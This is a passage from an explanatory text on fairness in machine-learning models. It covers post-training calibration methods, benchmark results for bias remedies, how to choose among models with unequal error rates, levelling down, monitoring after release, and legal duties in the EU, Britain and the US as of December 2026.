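The law restricts separate thresholds more than any other remedy. In the United States, a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust job test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, on the usual reading, sets a similar limit for lenders. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers set premiums by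 sex.

A college that adjusts for the version of a test takes less risk, because it treats everyone who took the same version alike. But if nearly everyone who took the easier version belongs to one ethnic group, the college will probably have to show that the versions really differ.

Remedies that use group membership only in training are easier to defend, because the finished model makes the same prediction for two people with identical files, though US law on race-based weights in training is less settled. In the EU, the deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act is easier to comply with when using reweighting or group DRO than when using a system that needs each person's ethnicity for every prediction.

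### Correcting a finished model

A company that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can correct the model's output if it has a set of cases with known answers. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) gives a method for this that needs no group labels and no access to the model's internal workings. A second, simple model, called an auditor, looks for kinds of cases in which the first model's predictions are too high or too low on average.

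If the auditor finds, for example, that predictions are too low for people with short credit histories who rent their homes, the algorithm raises those predictions and runs the auditor again, ideally on fresh data. It stops when no remaining pattern of errors exceeds a limit α. It also searches separately among the original "yes" and "no" answers, which helps keep accuracy from falling much in groups where it was already good. In tests on guessing sex from photographs, on predicting income and on a partly synthetic diagnosis task, accuracy improved for minority groups even though the algorithm had no data on who belonged to them.

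The auditor can find only patterns that show up in its features. If the college's records contain only scores, the auditor finds that 90% of applicants who score between 50 and 60 are ready. It lowers their predicted chance from 100% to 90%, and the college still admits them all. If the records also showed which version of the test each applicant took, the auditor would find and correct the error. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for small groups. At best, it limits a group's error rate to 2α divided by the group's share of the population. With α at 0.01, the limit is 4% for a group that makes up half the population and 20% for one that makes up a tenth, but there is effectively no limit for one that makes up 1%.

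#### Calibration within many groups

A model can satisfy multiaccuracy even if its predictions for a group are too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other. Multicalibration is stricter. It requires that predictions be calibrated, to within α, for every group in a large collection of overlapping groups (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*).

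Suppose 10% of borrowers in one community default, but the rate is 2% for those with savings and 18% for the rest. If a bank predicts a 10% risk for everyone in the community, its predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the savers. Multicalibration rules this out if community members with savings are one of the groups for which it requires calibration.

To achieve it, an algorithm divides predictions into bands and compares the predicted and observed rates for each group in each band. Where the rates differ by more than α, it shifts the predictions, then checks again, because a correction for one group can create a gap in an overlapping group. To handle new cases, *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains, the program keeps a list of the corrections and applies them in the same order.

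Each correction moves predictions closer to the observed rate, which lowers the average squared error on the data the algorithm uses. If the predicted rate in a band is 20% and the observed rate is 30%, raising the predictions by 10 percentage points lowers the average squared error there by 0.1², or 0.01. The corrections make the model more complex, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes. The algorithm also needs a lot of data. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of cases needed to guarantee that the original algorithm works on new data grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the permitted error, so halving α requires 16 times as many cases.

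Multicalibration doesn't equalise error rates, and it treats the labels as correct. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do not try to address bias already in the data. The algorithm that predicted patients' costs could have been multicalibrated for cost and still have directed too little help to Black patients.

#### Does it work in practice?

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. For simple neural networks trained on tables of data such as census records, multicalibration did not improve calibration for the worst group, because ordinary training had already produced good calibration. Multicalibration helped more with large image and language models. The results depended heavily on the settings, and older methods that adjust everyone's scores with a single curve sometimes did nearly as well.

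*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a newer algorithm from Meta, avoids some of these problems. It takes a list of features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups, and uses decision trees to find the combinations where predictions are off. It stops as soon as a further round makes predictions worse on data it has held back. On 11 public datasets, it reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56% across a very large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 12% for an older method, DFMC. For groups that people had named in advance, the reductions were 54% and 51%, so the newer algorithm's advantage is mostly in groups that nobody thought to list.

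Meta has used it on hundreds of models. In live tests it beat the existing correction on 24 of 27 models, and in a separate evaluation it improved overall calibration for 86% of 120 models. For the worst tenth of those 120, calibration error rose by about 8% or more, and by 26% or more in a later batch of 65. Most of the failures in a sample the researchers examined came from staff errors, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. These production figures are for all users combined, so they do not show that badly served groups gained.

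All of these corrections need reliable answers for some cases. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tries to relax this requirement by using weak labels, which carry only indirect information about the right answer, to estimate and correct the error.

### Declining to predict

A system can also withhold a prediction when confidence is low and pass the case to a person or a better test. If the college interviews everyone who scores between 50 and 60, it avoids all the errors without knowing anyone's group. It would have to hold 100 interviews for every 1,000 applicants, 90 of them with members of A whom the model would have classified correctly.

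The college would probably use the model's confidence to choose whom to interview. In that range the model is 90% confident, because 90% of the applicants are from A and ready, so interviewing everyone below 95% would catch the model's errors. If B made up only 4% of applicants, the model would be 96% confident and the college would interview nobody. The smaller a group is, the more confident a model can be while getting its members wrong. For example, langid.py classified a tweet in African-American English as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

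Referral can also burden one group more than another. If the clinic with the blood test sent every patient with a raised result for a second test, it would send 20% of group A and 50% of group B. The second test may prevent many wrong diagnoses, but members of B would wait and travel more often. A team should therefore count both referrals and errors by group. It should also check that the people who take over the difficult cases are more accurate than the model.

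### Which remedies hold up on new data

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared more than a dozen remedies on seven image datasets, six of them with pictures of people. They first tuned ordinary training carefully and chose the version that came closest to the best result for both groups. They then looked for a version of each remedy that improved on this baseline for both groups on validation data held back from training. Finally, they checked the chosen versions on separate test data.

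| Remedy | Datasets where both groups gained, validation | The same, on test data |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random changes to the training images) | 7 | 7 |
| DFR (retraining the last layer on balanced data) | 7 | 2 |
| FSCL (learning similar representations across groups) | 6 | 4 |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 4 | 3 |
| Drawing equally from groups | 3 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 2 | 1 |

Many of the differences were under a percentage point, so some of this instability is chance. A team that tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best on validation data will tend to pick one that did well partly by chance, just as a search through many groups finds gaps that vanish on new images. The team therefore needs a final test set that it has not used to make any choice. Even a gain that holds on that test set may disappear when another hospital uses the model.

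Tan and colleagues recommend trying random image changes before specialised methods, because these changes raised accuracy without group labels. But in their results, the accuracy gap widened on five of the seven datasets, since the better-served group gained more. Performance for the worst-served group improved on six datasets and stayed the same on the seventh. The method is a good choice for improving predictions across all groups, but a poor one if a team has promised to narrow the gap.

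They also found that the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), the learning rate and the pretrained starting point affected gaps more than the network's depth did. Methods for reducing gaps worked much better on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images, than on pictures of people, which suggests that the early successes with birds overstate how well the same methods work for demographic groups.

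*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks that use tabular data, such as predicting income and credit risk. Depending on the method, favourable predictions became substantially more common for the disadvantaged group in 38% to 84% of tasks, and substantially less common for the advantaged group in 31% to 63%. Earlier studies of image and text models had instead found that gaps shrank because performance fell, with no benefit to the worse-off group.

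To avoid the losses, the researchers applied one of the methods only to the disadvantaged group. Its members kept their gains, the other group's predictions stayed the same, and overall accuracy was about as good as when the method was applied to everyone. The share of people with a favourable prediction rose by only about one percentage point. A bank that can make a few more loans could accept that increase, but a care programme with a fixed number of places could not. This approach also requires the organisation to know each person's group and to treat groups differently, so the legal limits on separate thresholds may apply.

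## Deciding whether the remaining gap is acceptable

After trying the remedies, a team often has several candidate models, and the one with the fewest errors may not have the smallest gap. The team must choose one or release none. Suppose group A makes up 90% of users and group B 10%, and the team has four candidates. Each model's name gives its error rates for A and B.

| Model | Error rate for A | Error rate for B | Average error | Errors per 1,000 users |
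|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/12 | 2% | 12% | 3.0% | 30 |
| 3/9 | 3% | 9% | 3.6% | 36 |
| 6/6 | 6% | 6% | 6.0% | 60 |
| 12/12 | 12% | 12% | 12.0% | 120 |

### Four standards

A team that wants the lowest average error will choose 2/12. The best argument for this standard is that it counts every person equally. Among 1,000 users, switching from 2/12 to 3/9 prevents three errors in B but causes nine in A, and the team would have to explain to those nine people why their errors matter less. Someone who didn't know which group they were in would also have the lowest chance of a wrong answer with 2/12. But these arguments assume that an error does the same harm to everyone. If members of B already get worse service from other products, or have no alternative when this one fails, an error may harm them more.

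A team that insists on equal error will choose 6/6 or 12/12. The reasoning is that errors are a burden, and an organisation needs a good reason to put more of that burden on one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls this kind of fairness comparative, because it depends on how one group fares relative to another. It discusses Babic and Johnson King, who argue that an organisation should care equally about every group. They treat a ratio of false positives to false negatives that differs between groups as initial evidence that it does not.

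Minimising worst-group error means choosing 6/6. The idea resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that gives the least advantaged group the most. The standard is appealing because the team can truthfully tell B that no other candidate would have served it better. But it can cause many more errors than it prevents, since choosing 6/6 over 3/9 prevents three errors in B and causes 27 in A. It also needs a tie-break, because under this standard alone a model with error rates of 4% and 6% ranks no higher than one with 6% and 6%.

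A team can instead set a minimum quality for every group, then choose the model with the best average among those that reach it. With a cap of 10% on any group's error rate, only 3/9 and 6/6 qualify, and 3/9 has the lower average. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) illustrates the reasoning with an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only 40 units are available. If everyone gets four units, everyone dies, whereas unequal shares could save eight people. A service can have a similar threshold. If captions become too hard to follow once more than 10% of the words are wrong, cutting the error rate from 12% to 9% helps viewers much more than cutting it from 9% to 6%.

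The weakness of this standard is that the result depends on the cap. A cap of 8% would select 6/6, and a cap of 12% would select 2/12. A team can justify a cap by what users need, but not by picking a round number that its preferred model already meets.

The choice between the first three models depends on how many extra errors in A the team would accept to prevent one in B. A team that finds the philosophy too abstract may find it easier to agree on this number. Below three, 2/12 is best. Between three and nine, 3/9 is best, and above nine, 6/6 is. Fallah and colleagues mention the common practice of giving both groups equal total weight, whatever their size. Here that would count each error in B as nine errors in A, so 3/9 and 6/6 would tie.

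The standards also differ in what an outside auditor needs to see. Hertweck and colleagues point out that anyone can check equality or a minimum from one set of results, but a claim to have done the best for the worst-off depends on the available alternatives. The same is true of a claim to have the lowest average, so an auditor who sees only the released model can't verify either one.

### The levelling-down objection

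If equality were the only standard, error rates of 12/12 for two groups would be as good as 6/6 and better than 3/9, even though 3/9 means fewer errors for both groups than 12/12. Philosophers use the term levelling down for equality achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this, and that researchers rarely measure or report enough to justify it. They propose minimum standards for each group instead.

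One of their examples is cancer screening. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another. A developer could close the gap by making the model miss 20% in both. More people in the better-served group would then go undiagnosed, and nobody in the other group would get an earlier diagnosis.

#### How often it happens

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks on photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for any difference between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of cases where the right answer is "yes" that the model finds). Stronger penalties narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one the model already served worse.

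The penalty fails for the same reason as group DRO at its usual settings. A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so there is hardly any gap on those images to correct. The penalty can still narrow the gap on new images by making the network worse, since even a model that answers at random has equal true positive rates across groups. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by the accuracy of the worst-served group. They raised that accuracy by generating extra, varied training images for whichever group was doing worst.

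The same can happen with medical models. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) penalised differences between groups' predictions across several health databases and outcomes. They found that performance within groups got worse in almost every case.

Tan and colleagues' comparison of remedies on image datasets gives a rough idea of how often remedies leave both groups worse off. On test data, both groups did worse than with carefully tuned ordinary training in 39 of 90 combinations of method and dataset, and both did better in 29. For the two methods that directly penalise differences between groups, both groups did worse in 9 of 14 combinations. In a skin cancer task, one of these methods narrowed the gap in ranking quality between younger and older patients from 4.1 to 3.1 points, but ranking quality for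 the worse-served group fell from 84.7% to 82.6%. Chance could explain many of the 90 differences, but the researchers favoured versions that had helped both groups on validation data, which should have made harm less common.

Adjusting thresholds after training can reduce accuracy even more. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested this on four prediction tasks using US census survey data. Setting thresholds to equalise false positive and false negative rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. The method can't give a group better error rates than the model's scores for that group allow, so it brings every group down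 to what is possible for the group with the least informative scores. A careful auditor would have noticed most of these losses, since only 1.7% of the cases in which the method narrowed a gap by race or sex met Tomar's own condition of losing no more than one point of accuracy.

Levelling down isn't inevitable. In tests on tabular data by Chen, Li and colleagues, disadvantaged groups often received more favourable predictions, although a favourable prediction isn't always correct.

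Levelling down can also reduce opportunities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates an advertising platform that must treat men and women equally when showing high-stakes adverts, such as those for jobs. When competition from other advertisers affects women's adverts much more than men's, the platform does best by showing men fewer high-stakes adverts and women no more than before. A rule that the total number of high-stakes adverts must not fall prevents this, and the platform bears the loss instead of its users.

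*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested real adverts under a system Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured. But it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people in total saw adverts for opportunities, which the settlement had no rule against.

#### Replies from defenders of equality

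Some philosophers accept that equality can require levelling down and still think equality matters. Hertweck and colleagues cite G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who defend equality as the best account of justice considered apart from other values. On this view, 12/12 is better than 3/9 in one respect but much worse in others, so a sensible team would still reject it.

Another reply is that how an organisation treats people matters more than the pattern of results. A company wrongs B's members if it neglects them because they bring in little revenue. Making the product worse for A would equalise the error rates without correcting that neglect, so someone who values equality for this reason need not welcome levelling down.

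The case for equal accuracy is strongest where people compete. If an employer's software transcribes one applicant far more accurately than another applicant for the same job, the first has an advantage. Making both transcripts equally bad removes that advantage, which helps the applicant who had the worse transcript. In cancer screening, by contrast, one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing away from other patients unless treatment is scarce.

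A team can also keep equality as a goal but first reject any model if another candidate is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The team would then reject 12/12 and choose 6/6 as the most equal of the remaining models. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea during training. Its method searches for the model that does best on a chosen fairness measure among models where no group could gain without another losing.

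### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

Fallah and colleagues study what they call the fairness–accuracy trade-off. They define accuracy as a low prediction error for each group, measured against the recorded outcome, and fairness as a small difference between the groups' errors. They assume that one model of a given type must serve everyone. Under these conditions, there is a set of best possible models, and switching from one to another can improve fairness only by making accuracy worse.

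Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general trade-off between the two. In his view, accuracy is always relative to what the developer chose to predict, which is only a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. A hiring model may predict how closely applicants resemble current staff, when the employer wants to know who would do the job well. If the stand-in is biased against a group, a correction can lower measured accuracy and still improve decisions. The care programme's change of label from cost to chronic conditions fits this argument well.

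Cofone also argues that some definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates, already include accuracy, so the two can't conflict. This is less convincing, because equal error rates restrict how errors are distributed, not how many there are. The 6/6 model satisfies that definition but makes twice as many errors as the 2/12 model.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about what can change. In the college example, equalizing error rates lowered accuracy by four points when the college kept one cutoff and the same records, but did not lower it once the college also recorded the test version. A developer who says that fairness would reduce accuracy too much should therefore explain what the model predicts, and which other labels, features and training methods the team tried.

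The philosophers Lazar and Stone, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. Their test leaves "unreasonably" undefined, but a team that never looked for a better model would struggle to show that its model passes.

### Comparing the model with the present service

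The four standards rank candidate models, but people may be better off without any of the models. Suppose clerks now handle the requests, with error rates of 5% for A and 14% for B. Releasing 2/12 would help both groups, but a team that looked only at the gap would miss this benefit because the gap would grow from 9 points to 10. If the clerks' error rates were 5% and 7%, both 2/12 and 3/9 would make B worse off, which a team would miss if it looked only at the average.

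To make this comparison, the team has to test the present service by group, on similar cases. It should also compare what happens after a mistake. A clerk who mishears a name can ask again, while a program may submit the form with the error. Where there is no service, even a poor model can sometimes help, but a wrong dose in a machine translation may be more dangerous than an instruction the patient knows they can't read.

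If 3/9 made nine errors in a test on 100 members of B, the 95% interval for B's error rate would run from about 5% to 16%, so the test wouldn't show that the model meets a 10% cap. A team that can't test enough people to settle the question could first run a limited trial in which staff check the results.

Release and withdrawal are not the only options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
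|---|---|---|
| Release | Every group reaches the chosen standard and does at least as well as now | The test left out a group |
| Restrict the use | The model is good enough for dictation but not for scoring interviews | Customers ignore the limit |
| Warn | People can act on the warning, for example by checking a doubtful reading | Badly served users have to do the extra work |
| Provide a human alternative | Errors are serious and staff can handle the cases | The alternative is slow, or people don't know they need it |
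| Withhold | Errors are serious and no safeguard would prevent enough of them | Everyone loses the benefit |

A warning helps a doctor who can order a more accurate blood test, but does little for a job applicant who has to use the employer's software. A human alternative works best if anyone can choose it without stating their group or proving that the model failed. The alternative also has to stay as good as it was. If most of group A moves to the new system and the organisation then cuts clerks, group B may get slower service than before, even if its members never use the model.

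Withholding a model can be levelling down. If B could keep its present service at the same quality, refusing to release a model that helps only A would deny A that benefit without helping B. The case for withholding is much stronger when people can't avoid the model, or when its errors about B affect decisions somebody else makes.

### What to record and monitor

The choice of model can be surprisingly unstable. Tomar reran complete audits with a different random seed, which changed both the random steps in training and the sample of data. The recommended method changed in 53.8% of comparisons, even though every person's group was known. Hiding some or all of the group labels during training changed it in only 37.3%. Tomar recommends that an audit report the full set of candidates, the effects on combinations of groups and how much the results would vary anyway. A useful record of a release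 decision would therefore contain:

- every serious candidate, including the rejected ones, with error rates and sample sizes for each group
- the standard the team applied, any cap it set and the reasons for both
- the present service's error rates for the same groups
- how much the results changed when the team repeated the training and testing
- groups and combinations of groups that the team could not test
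- the model version, the threshold and the permitted uses
- the results that would lead the team to restrict or withdraw the model, and the person responsible for doing so

After release, the overall error rate can change even if the model does not. Suppose the error rate is 3% for group A and 9% for group B. The average is 3.6% when B makes up 10% of users, and it rises to 4.8% if B's share grows to 30%. If badly served members of B stop using the service and B's share drops to 2%, the average falls to 3.1%, which a manager may mistake for progress. The team should therefore track each group's error rate and how many of its members still use the service.

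It often takes time to find out whether a prediction was right. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. In the meantime, the team can monitor signs such as how often users correct an answer or staff overrule it, and how many people ask for the human alternative. Complaints are a poor measure, because people who never see an error can't complain about it. Regular checks on a random sample, with extra cases from small groups, are more reliable.

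Those checks can be slow to reveal a problem in a small group. With 200 checked cases a month from B, the margin of error around a rate of 9% is about 4 points, so a rise to 12% could go unnoticed. Pooling a year's cases would reduce the margin to about 1.1 points. The team should look at the accumulated results as well as the latest month's, and decide in advance what would trigger action. It should also repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the threshold or how the model is used.

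### Legal duties in December 2026

In the EU, the AI Act's main duties to test and disclose performance by group are not yet in force. They apply to high-risk systems and require providers to examine their data for bias. Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups on which customers will use it. The technical file for regulators must include accuracy for those groups. Article 72 requires providers to monitor systems after sale, but none of these provisions sets a maximum gap between groups.

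For stand-alone systems, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), this category includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the date as 2 August 2028.

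In Britain, the most relevant duty is in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which since April 2011 has required public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court ruled this way without finding that the software was biased. A public body therefore can't assume that software is unbiased because the supplier hasn't said otherwise. The Act also bans unjustified indirect discrimination by private employers and service providers, but it doesn't expressly require them to measure or publish error rates by group.

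The United States has separate federal, state and city rules. The most specific is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have had an independent audit of it within the past year, and must publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people, or gives them high scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to measure errors, so it may not show whether the tool rejects good candidates from one group more often than those from another. The auditor may also leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

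California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, don't require testing, but they make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone brings a discrimination claim. In health care, a 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. They had to start by May 2025. The rule did not prescribe a test or require them to publish results by group.
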